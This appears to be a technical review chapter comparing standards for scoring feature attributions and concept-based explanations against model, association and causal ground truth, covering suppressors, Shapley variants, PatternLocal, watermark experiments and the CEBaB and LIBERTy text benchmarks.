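CausalDS determines identifiability from the graph alone, without assumptions about the form of the equations. In one scene, rainfall is a hidden confounder that two instruments estimate. Qwen 3.6 35B treated the effect as identifiable and failed the question, although it had correctly abstained on the same problem with three other stories. The failure is fair under this rule, because Qwen neither stated nor checked the extra assumptions it needed. But when the running example has linear equations and two valid proxies for motivation, an analyst can recover the true effect, and CausalDS would still count abstention as the correct answer.

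The rule also gives no credit for bounds or a sensitivity analysis. In a scene with an instrument, an agent that correctly calculated the range of possible effects would get the same zero as one that made up a number. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that the abstention score therefore measures whether an agent adopts their standard, and does not cover every defensible analysis. They also note that human raters have not judged how plausible the scenes are, and that all the agents used the same software setup, with one reasoning setting for each model.

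## Explaining the model and explaining the world

A feature attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to a model's prediction. Its correctness depends on whether the tester compares it with what the model computes, with the statistical relation between the feature and the target, or with the feature's causal effect on the target.

### Model, association and cause

In the running example, a predictor trained on T alone computes 2T. An attribution of 2 per unit of training correctly describes the model, because raising T by 1 raises the prediction by 2. It also correctly describes the association between training and earnings, because people with one more unit of training earn 2 more on average. But it overstates the causal effect of training, which is 1. Examining the model more closely would not reveal this error, because the model contains nothing about motivation.

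The model standard and the association standard disagree about suppressors, which improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example. A signal s and a disturbance d are independent, and the table has two columns:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best predictor of the target s is x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. But x2 alone contains no information about s. If s and d each have variance 1, the best prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, which leaves half of the variance in s unexplained, and adding x2 explains the rest.

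The weight on x2 comes from a collider effect. Signal and disturbance both affect x1, so among cases with the same x1, a larger disturbance means a smaller signal. Neither x1 nor x2 affects the signal, so both should score 0 under the causal standard.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Slope of the target on this feature alone | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, running example | 2 | 2 | 1 |
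| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

### The dispute over suppressors

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues consider it an error to attribute importance to a suppressor. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. They are concerned about the conclusions people draw from attributions. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. If an attribution map highlights both regions, a researcher may conclude that both are involved in the disease.

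Engineers can make a similar mistake when they look for shortcuts, such as a model's use of the chest tube in an X-ray to recognise a disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish a confounder from a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues warn in *Feature salience* (2026) that an engineer who removes a suppressor to correct a model may make it less accurate for no benefit.

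Many popular methods assign importance to suppressors, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). For a linear model, gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction backwards through a neural network, return the weights. They therefore give x2 a score of −1.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue instead that an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. By that standard, leaving out x2 is an error. If the instrument that records x2 starts to read 1 too high, every prediction falls by 1, and an engineer whose explanation gives x2 a score of 0 has no reason to check the instrument. Clark and colleagues accept that a change in a suppressor's distribution can make a model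 fail on new data.

Requiring an association with the target also causes problems when features matter only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. The two coins together determine the target, but neither is associated with it alone, so testing one feature at a time would make both appear unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026) agree in *cc-Shapley* that one-at-a-time measures are not enough.

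The two sides mostly disagree about what "important" should mean. The model does give x2 a weight of −1, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that x2 carries information about the target. Testers should apply the association standard to methods recommended for finding shortcuts or making scientific discoveries. The model standard fits better when engineers use a method to monitor a model in service.

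### Turning each standard into a score

To apply the model standard, a tester changes an input and records how the trained model's output changes. Lowering x2 by 1 raises the prediction by 1. For the association standard, the designer marks the features that depend on the target and measures how much of the attribution falls on the other features. A method that returns the weights 1 and −1 puts half of its total absolute attribution on x2, which does not depend on the target. For the causal standard, the tester sets the feature in the SCM and reruns the simulation. Setting x2 leaves the signal unchanged, so the true score of x2 is 0.

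A method cannot do well on all three standards. If it gives x1 all the credit, as the association standard requires, its answer overlaps by only 50% with the correct answer under the model standard, which gives each feature half. Clark and colleagues object that the usual tests of faithfulness to a model therefore reward methods for crediting suppressors.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model standard, defining the true importance of a part of the input as the model's output for the full input minus its output without that part. Replacing part of a photograph with a blank patch can distort this measurement, because the patch looks unlike anything in the training data and may itself affect the output. The team avoids this problem by using FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as beaks and wings. The software can redraw a bird without its wings,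 and the training data include birds with missing parts.

The team reduced the birds to silhouettes and also converted each outline into a time series of distances from the bird's centre. A third dataset has three numerical features. They tested nine attribution methods on the three datasets. The similarity score measures the overlap between true and estimated importance, and a perfect score is 1.

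| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Three numerical features | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

The ranking of explanation methods depends on the score used. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case, has the lowest similarity score on silhouettes. But on the same images, it is the best at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels, scoring 0.93 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

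Gradient's near-perfect result is also less impressive than it looks. For numerical features, the team lowered a feature by one of 100 small steps instead of removing it. Gradient measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, which is almost the same as measuring the effect of such a step. The other methods may have scored lower because they measure something else, such as the difference from a baseline of zero.

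### Averaging over subsets of features

Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors gives a high reading, and both do. The alarm still sounds when either sensor is removed, so each gets a score of 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by averaging. The tester adds the features one by one, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change across all the orders. In the alarm example, whichever sensor is added first accounts for the whole change, so compared with two low readings, each sensor's value is one half. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

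The size of each feature's contribution depends on how the tester fills in the features not yet added. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes two options. The observational version uses values that tend to occur with those of the known features. The interventional version treats the missing features as independent of the known ones.

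Suppose the table in the running example includes motivation U, but the model still computes 2T. For someone with T = 1 and U = 1, the prediction is 2. The interventional version attributes all of this to T and none to U. The observational version attributes 1 to each, even though the model never uses U, because knowing U = 1 alone raises the expected prediction to 2.

Liu and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data". They recommend the interventional version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the observational version for finding the causal features in a drug response. The recommendation for drug response is too strong. When T is the only feature, both versions attribute 2 per unit to T, but its causal effect is 1 per unit.

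The XAI-Bench test suite was an early attempt to score attributions exactly. Observational Shapley values require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every subset of features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and a real dataset has few or no matching rows for most of them. XAI-Bench draws its features from known distributions, such as a multivariate normal, so the software can calculate these conditional distributions. One of its scores is the correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values. Another, called faithfulness, takes less compute and uses the change in the model's output when a single feature is missing. The tester can also vary how strongly the features are correlated.

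### The breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Exact Shapley values can still mislead. Martin and Haufe simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test, against their doctor's instructions. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes, and C is the carbohydrate content of the breakfast, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it helps to interpret the reading. With G = 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if C was 20, 21% if it was 60, and well below 1% if it was 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Conventional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as lowering the risk, and a reader could take this as dietary advice.

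Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. Conventional Shapley values compare predictions among patients with the same observed glucose reading, which is a collider. In cc-Shapley, the reading is set from outside instead, which cuts it off from both diabetes and breakfast. The contribution of a feature X, given a set S of other features, becomes

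E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected value. Carbohydrates now get exactly 0.

The correction has a drawback, as the two-column example shows. When there is no signal and the disturbance is 2, x1 and x2 are both 2 and the prediction is 0. In cc-Shapley, x2 counts as a cause of x1.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
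| cc-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unlike cc-Shapley, both conventional versions of Shapley values assign importance to the suppressor. But the cc-Shapley values don't add up to the prediction, so they don't fully account for what the model computed.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear SCMs with eight features each. They compared one feature's coefficient before and after adding a second feature to the calculation. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. The method inferred the causal graphs from the data, but the simulated data met the algorithm's assumptions of linear equations, non-normal noise and no hidden confounders.

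In another simulation, the features were body mass index (BMI), a glucose reading and average blood sugar. Conventional Shapley values showed a high BMI as lowering the risk of diabetes. The contribution of BMI by itself was positive, but it makes up only a third of the Shapley average, and collider effects in the other terms outweighed it. cc-Shapley showed a high BMI as raising the risk.

A similar pattern appeared in real measurements of eight proteins. One protein had a slightly positive association with the target by itself, but its Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values stayed positive. The correct values are unknown for real data, so this shows only that cc-Shapley stays closer to the simple association.

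cc-Shapley intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring, so its score does not estimate that feature's effect. With T as the only feature in the running example, it gives 2 per unit. An earlier method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the scored feature, so with the true equations it would give 1. In the breakfast example, do-Shapley would give every feature 0, because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes.

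### From weights to patterns

Another way to remove credit from suppressors is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Haufe and colleagues proposed this for linear models in 2014. In the two-column example, the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with x1 and 0 with x2. The calculation uses the model's output instead of the true target, so the result still describes what this model responds to.

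Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal extends the idea to nonlinear models. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around one case, as LIME does. It then uses training data from the same neighbourhood to find how each feature varies with the approximation's output. They prove that a suppressor in a three-feature example gets a score of exactly 0.

That proof uses the covariances of the whole population, and restricting the data to a neighbourhood changes them. In the two-column example, suppose nearby cases are weighted more heavily, using a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The covariances with the output become 0.4 for x1 and −0.2 for x2, so the suppressor again gets half as much credit as the real signal, with the opposite sign. As the neighbourhood narrows, the result describes the individual case more accurately, but it also moves closer to the original weights and so protects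 less against suppressors.

The main test, XAI-TRIS, uses 64 × 64 images in which T-shaped and L-shaped blocks determine the class, and the designers know which pixels belong to the blocks. Smoothing the background noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use background pixels as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two nonlinear tasks. But when the blocks could move and rotate in smooth noise, simple edge detectors, which ignore the model, did about as well or better.

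Gjølbye and colleagues also used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the distance between each method's importance map and the true lesions (lower is better), and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 only | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
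| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.158 | 55% |

The team concludes that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods, but on the scans this holds for only one of these three measures. Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than all the gradient methods, although their results varied much more from image to image. Even PatternLocal's strongest scores fell mostly outside the lesions.

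The tuning also favours PatternLocal. For each method with adjustable settings, the team searched for the values that brought its maps closest to the true answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four such settings, while several competitors had none. This kind of tuning isn't possible on real scans, because the true answers are unknown.

### Cats, dogs and watermarks

In a well-known 2019 demonstration, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on pictures of horses. The researchers concluded that LRP had exposed the model's use of the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

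They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, so the watermark did not predict the animal but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The team trained 25 neural networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below are the percentage of dog–cat pairs in which the model rated the dog as more dog-like.

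| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The models trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when it stopped being informative. The balanced models did equally well everywhere. A method that detects shortcuts should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded models.

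With all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermark area got about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever images the model had been trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest in models trained on images without watermarks.

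Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to visually striking parts of an image. The methods clearly fail under the association standard. The result is less decisive under the model standard because the importance measure does not include how much the watermark changed each model's output. Models trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so some of the importance assigned to the watermarks may have been accurate.

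A second experiment makes that defence harder to maintain. The team reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new models, which were about as accurate as before. The pictures looked the same, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. This is probably because these methods measure contributions relative to zero, which means black in the original encoding and white in the reversed one. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance.

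The team found similar behaviour with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, some of which they had lightened or darkened. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. All of these results come from one type of neural network and default settings. Haufe also co-authored this study and the cc-Shapley and PatternLocal papers, so much of the evidence against standard attributions comes from one circle of researchers.

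### Attributing the bias itself

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each recorded covariate contributes to confounding, rather than to a prediction. It calculates the bias that remains after adjusting for each subset of covariates. A covariate's score is the average amount of bias it removes, and the scores add up to the bias of the unadjusted comparison. If the running example had a column for motivation (U), adjusting for it would reduce the bias from 1 to 0, so U would score 1.

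This differs from explaining a model that predicts treatment effects. In one simulation, a covariate C influences who gets treated and raises everyone's outcome equally, while another covariate, M, changes the size of the effect. ConfoundingSHAP assigns attribution to C, whereas an explanation of the predicted effect should assign it to M, because C's influence cancels when the untreated outcome is subtracted from the treated one.

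In a simulation with 17 covariates, five of them confounders, the method ranked the confounders in the top five places across ten runs. The covariates were independent of each other, which makes them easier to tell apart than real covariates. A second test used records of 1,054 people from a randomised HIV trial. The method identified the confounders when the treatment and outcome were simulated, and it scored the same covariates close to zero when the real randomised treatment was used.

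The method treats the estimate that adjusts for every covariate as the truth, so it assumes no hidden confounders. In the earlier example, adjusting for distance from the training centre raises the slope from 2 to 2.33. The method would therefore take 2.33 as the true effect and report a bias of −0.33 due to distance. The actual bias of the unadjusted slope is 1, and all of it comes from motivation.

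### What a hidden cause would add

None of these experiments includes a hidden confounder. XAI-Bench, XAI-TRIS and the cc-Shapley simulations use recorded features that are correlated or share effects. ConfoundingSHAP's confounders are all in the data table. The watermark study motivates its test by describing a photographer who is an unrecorded common cause, but it does not simulate one. Its simulator adds the watermark according to the animal, and the watermark is part of the model's input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not need a hidden confounder because they grade explanations only against the model.

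A hidden confounder matters only under the causal standard. To include one, a tester could train the predictor on T without U, then report each attribution's distance from 2 as its error in describing the model and its distance from 1 as its error in estimating the effect of T.

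## Testing explanations of language models on generated texts

A language model that screens job applications receives text that doesn't list properties such as gender and experience separately. One word may reveal the applicant's gender, while evidence of experience may be spread over several paragraphs. Researchers call these high-level properties concepts, and a concept-based explanation estimates how much each concept changes the model's output. To test such an explanation, a researcher needs to know what the model would have output for the same person's application if the concept had been different.

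### The effect of a concept

Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x, and let C be a concept that changes from c to c′. The average causal concept effect is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E is the mean over the texts that the process would produce. The individual causal concept effect is the model's output for the text that the same process would have produced with C = c′ and the same noise, minus f(x). The first is a kind of ATE and the second a counterfactual. If the model outputs probabilities for several classes, each effect is a list with one change per class.

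Suppose everyone in the running example writes a letter that states their training T and motivation U exactly, and a model predicts earnings of T + 2U from the letter. One more unit of training raises the prediction by 1, so the concept effect of training is 1. Comparing letters from people with different amounts of training gives an estimate of 2, because people with more training are also more motivated.

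Motivation poses a different problem. A person with one more unit of motivation would also have taken one more unit of training, so the prediction would rise by 3. Editing only the sentence about motivation raises the prediction by 2. Both figures describe the model correctly, but only 3 is the total effect of motivation.

### Restaurant reviews with human edits

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), the first large test of this kind, had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, changing one concept at a time. The concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unknown. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint and leave the comments on the decor and the waiter alone. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts, and five people gave each text a star rating.

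In 99% of the workers' edits, most of the people who checked the text agreed that the concept had its intended value. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a fine-tuned BERT model's ratings by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model gave service more weight than human readers did.

Most explanation methods predicted the changes in the model's output poorly. A simple baseline did best overall. It looks for another review with the desired combination of concepts and uses the model's output for that review. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) later reported much better results from having a language model edit the review. With a few examples in the prompt, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the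 paper's best matching method and 0.66 for a random match.

### An edit is not a counterfactual

The reference answers in CEBaB are reviews edited by people who were not at the restaurant. If the lobster had been bad, the original diner might also have been less forgiving about the waiter, or might have written two angry lines instead of a paragraph. Nobody can work out what the diner would have written without knowing the process that produced the original review. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) therefore calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals".

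Language models that edit a text also tend to change things they were not told to change. If a model rewrites a review to make it negative and also corrects the spelling, comparing the result with the original mixes the effects of tone and spelling. *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining the models that score chatbot answers, deals with this by having the language model rewrite the text a second time to reverse the change in tone. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them isolates the effect of tone, provided both introduce similar side effects. But a second rewrite cannot add changes that the first should have included, such as the extra training that comes with higher motivation.

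### How LIBERTy generates a counterfactual

In LIBERTy, the test by Toker and colleagues, the writer is part of the SCM. For a dataset of personal statements by job applicants, the procedure has four steps:

1. The computer draws the applicant's gender, race and age. It then calculates education, work experience and other concepts from equations with random noise.
2. It draws a persona, such as a reason for choosing the profession, and a template, which is an outline based on a real personal statement.
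3. GPT-4o writes the statement from the concept values, the persona and the template, with random word choice turned off. It does not see the causal graph.
4. For the counterfactual, the computer changes one concept, keeps the noise, and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new statement with the same persona and template.

This is the standard three-step procedure for counterfactuals, with stored noise. The persona and template vary the texts. Without them, each combination of concepts would produce only one text, and all the texts would have much the same generic story.

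The equation for education shows how changing one attribute can change others. It adds the numerical codes for race, age group and gender, multiplies the sum by 0.4, adds noise, and rounds the result to a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). A Hispanic woman aged 40 has the codes 1, 1 and 0. If her noise is 0.35, the result is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male raises the result to 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Education also affects whether the applicant has a professional certificate, so the counterfactual statement may mention one that the original did not. An editor told only to change the gender would probably leave the qualifications unchanged.

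The three datasets cover different kinds of text:

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A personal statement | One of three levels of applicant quality | 998 |

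The team tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the simulated texts, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

### Scoring the size and the order of effects

Error distance measures how far an explanation's estimates are from the true individual effects. It treats both as vectors and averages three measures: the straight-line distance between them, their cosine distance (which compares only direction), and the difference in their lengths.

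Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. Here is an invented example for one applicant:

| Change | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a degree, true effect | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Add a degree, explanation | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Add a certificate, true effect | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Add a certificate, explanation | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

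For the degree, the three distances are 0.14, 0.06 and 0.09, so the error distance is about 0.10. To check the order, we subtract the certificate's effects from the degree's. The true differences are −0.20, +0.05 and +0.15, and the explanation's are −0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Multiplying the explanation's numbers by ten would make its error distance much worse but leave order-faithfulness unchanged, so order-faithfulness is useful for methods whose scores have no natural scale.

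Gat and colleagues introduced order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for an explanation. They proved that a method that uses only observed data cannot always meet it, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order of effects without changing the distribution of the texts. Suppose the letters also mention volunteering, V, which is unrelated to training and motivation, and the model predicts T + 1.5V + 2U. A simple comparison of letters ranks training above volunteering, with effects of 2 and 1.5, but the true effects are 1 and 1.5.

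They also proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always get the order right if these texts lead, on average, to the same predictions as a real intervention. LIBERTy can test whether a language model's edits meet this condition.

### Matching did better than editing

The table shows the average results for explanations of individual texts. The matching methods find the three most similar texts in which the concept already has its new value, and average them.

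| Method | How it works | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Matches texts using an encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Matches on the predicted probabilities of the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Matches on the predicted values of the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Matches texts using a general model of sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
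| PT Match | Matches texts using an encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept inside the model (disease data and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generated counterfactuals had performed best on CEBaB but now did worse than every matching method. Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because the reference answers were human edits of short reviews, and the models edit such reviews much as people do. On this view, CEBaB measured how well a method imitates human editing.

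A likely reason for the poor results of generated counterfactuals is that GPT-4o rewrites the whole post, while Gemini edits the existing one, and a light edit may leave the prediction unchanged. If neither of two edits has an effect, the difference between them is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign. This might explain why order-faithfulness fell to 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the disease data, when random guessing would give about 0.5. An editor also cannot know how far a change in one concept should alter the others, but this cannot be the main reason for the poor results. Generated counterfactuals did worst on the disease data, with an error of 0.67 and order-faithfulness of 0.36, even though most symptoms there affect no other symptom, so there is usually nothing else to change.

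FT Match, the winning method, also had an advantage because it uses a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the label, and one of the explained models is a DeBERTa fine-tuned for the same task. FT Match's error was 0.16 for the DeBERTa model, compared with 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the personal statements, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for FT Match.

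The choice of editing prompt did not determine which method performed better. The team tried four prompts on the personal statements. For all the other experiments, they used the one that distinguishes confounders from mediators, which they described as the best. In their own figures, a prompt that simply lists all the concepts did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 and order-faithfulness of 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the chosen prompt. FT Match did clearly better than both, averaging 0.28 and 0.79 for the same three models.

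The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to rank concepts by their importance across a whole dataset. It ordered 33% to 45% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, which is worse than guessing. FT Match ordered 78% to 88% correctly.

### Erasing a concept inside the model

LEACE changes the model's internal representation of a text, which is a list of numbers. It removes all the information about a concept that a linear formula could extract, while altering the rest as little as possible. The resulting change in the model's prediction is LEACE's estimate of the concept's effect. Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data, where erasing a symptom can represent a patient who doesn't have it. Erasing an applicant's gender would not show how the model treats an applicant of another gender.

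On the same data and models, LEACE had an error of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for generated counterfactuals and 0.29 for FT Match. The letters show one way erasure can fail. Suppose the model represents each letter by two numbers, T for training and U for motivation, and predicts T + 2U. Because U also carries information about training, LEACE removes T and replaces U with U − T/2, the part of motivation unrelated to training. The prediction becomes 2U − T, which is 2T lower than before, so the estimated effect of training is 2 per unit instead of 1. Symptoms in the disease data are related in a similar way, because they share the disease as a cause.

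The implementation may also have contributed. According to the paper, the team fitted the erasure to the model's final layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the model may encode the same information differently. The result is therefore weak evidence against erasure in general. In CEBaB, an earlier erasure method called INLP tied for first at predicting the direction of effects.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

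The same counterfactuals show how much each model's predictions change when a concept changes. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. The last row gives the concept's true effect on the simulated label.

| | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Violence: department | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
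| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The figures only partly support this. On the violence data, Llama 3.1 reacted just as weakly to the nurse's department as to race, so it seems to have been insensitive to everything. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was higher than the true effect, but this may reflect its strong reaction to department, which race affects in the simulator. Neither model had seen the simulated labels during training, so there was little reason to expect their sensitivities to match the true effects.

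### The writing model's habits

The counterfactuals may depend on GPT-4o's writing habits. In one published pair of personal statements, a digital marketer's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. No other listed concept changes, but the new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. A screening model may react more to these achievements than to her background.

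The team responds that GPT-4o is part of the simulated world, so whatever it adds when a concept changes is part of that concept's effect. This makes the reference answer exact for the simulator, but the effect of status then includes GPT-4o's own associations with status. It may also include arbitrary differences, because even with random word choice turned off, a small change in the prompt can change the wording later in the text, much as one extra random draw can make two simulated epidemics diverge.

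GPT-4o may also leave out facts. Human annotators could find or infer 98% of the concept values in the nurse interviews and all of those in the forum posts, but only 85% in the personal statements. The team suspects that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, describe a related problem, in which a language model replaces unusual facts with typical ones. For example, the SCM may specify a person with a high income who spends little, but the model describes a big spender. Discarding such texts would cause selection bias, because unusual cases fail most often. Their system instead keeps the facts, tells the model what it got wrong, and has it try again. The largest models they tested succeeded in more than 96% of cases. Cases that fail every attempt are still missing from the data, so this reduces selection bias but does not eliminate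 it.

Another objection is that the causal graphs are not realistic. The equation for education, for instance, treats race as a number from 0 to 3. Toker and colleagues do not claim that their graphs are true, but reply that an explanation has to describe the model, wherever its inputs come from. This is a good defence of comparing methods on these graphs, but the effects themselves still depend on the graph. In the letter example, motivation has an effect of 3 on the same model's prediction if it leads people to take more training, and 2 if it does not. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in LIBERTy therefore depends partly on the simulator.

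Results from generated texts may not carry over to human writing. *iTAG* (2026) reports that scores on its generated texts were highly predictive of scores on matching real ones, but it tested methods that extract causal graphs from text, not methods that explain models. The models in LIBERTy are also old for late 2026. A newer model might edit texts better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, so the low ranking of generated counterfactuals needs a new test.

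### A hidden cause that shows in the text

LIBERTy has no hidden confounder. The simulator gives GPT-4o every concept to write into the text, apart from occasional omissions. The explanation methods are not given the true concept values, but classifiers can predict them from the text with 90% to 96% accuracy. The persona and template are hidden, but the computer draws them independently of the concepts. To add a hidden confounder, a tester could leave one concept, such as motivation in the letters, off the list that the explanation method receives. If training were the only concept on the list, the method would probably report an effect of 2 instead of 1.

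The earlier paper *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) does include a hidden cause, but for a different task, estimating the effect of a treatment when the confounder leaves traces only in text. Its example is vitamin D deficiency and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The patient's socioeconomic status affects both and is missing from the tabular data, but it influences what the doctor writes in the notes.

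In the simulator, the treatment raises the probability of the outcome by 0.1, but an analyst who ignores the hidden cause would estimate an effect of −0.1. The hidden cause changes which words the text generator tends to produce. One setting controls how different these tendencies are for the two values of the hidden cause, and another controls how strongly they affect the generated text. The experiments used three generators: one with a vocabulary of 16 words, a topic model that ignores word order, and a small version of GPT-2.

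With the 16-word vocabulary and the strongest settings, all four estimation methods came within 0.05 of the truth. With GPT-2 text, two matching methods and a weighting method had errors of 0.10 to 0.16 at the strongest settings, compared with about 0.20 for ignoring the text. The fourth method, which predicts the hidden cause from the text and corrects for the classifier's mistakes, had an error of 0.01, but it needed the true value of the hidden cause for half of the 10,000 texts. An analyst with complete records for 200 patients could ignore the text, adjust for the hidden cause directly, and get an average error of 0.05.

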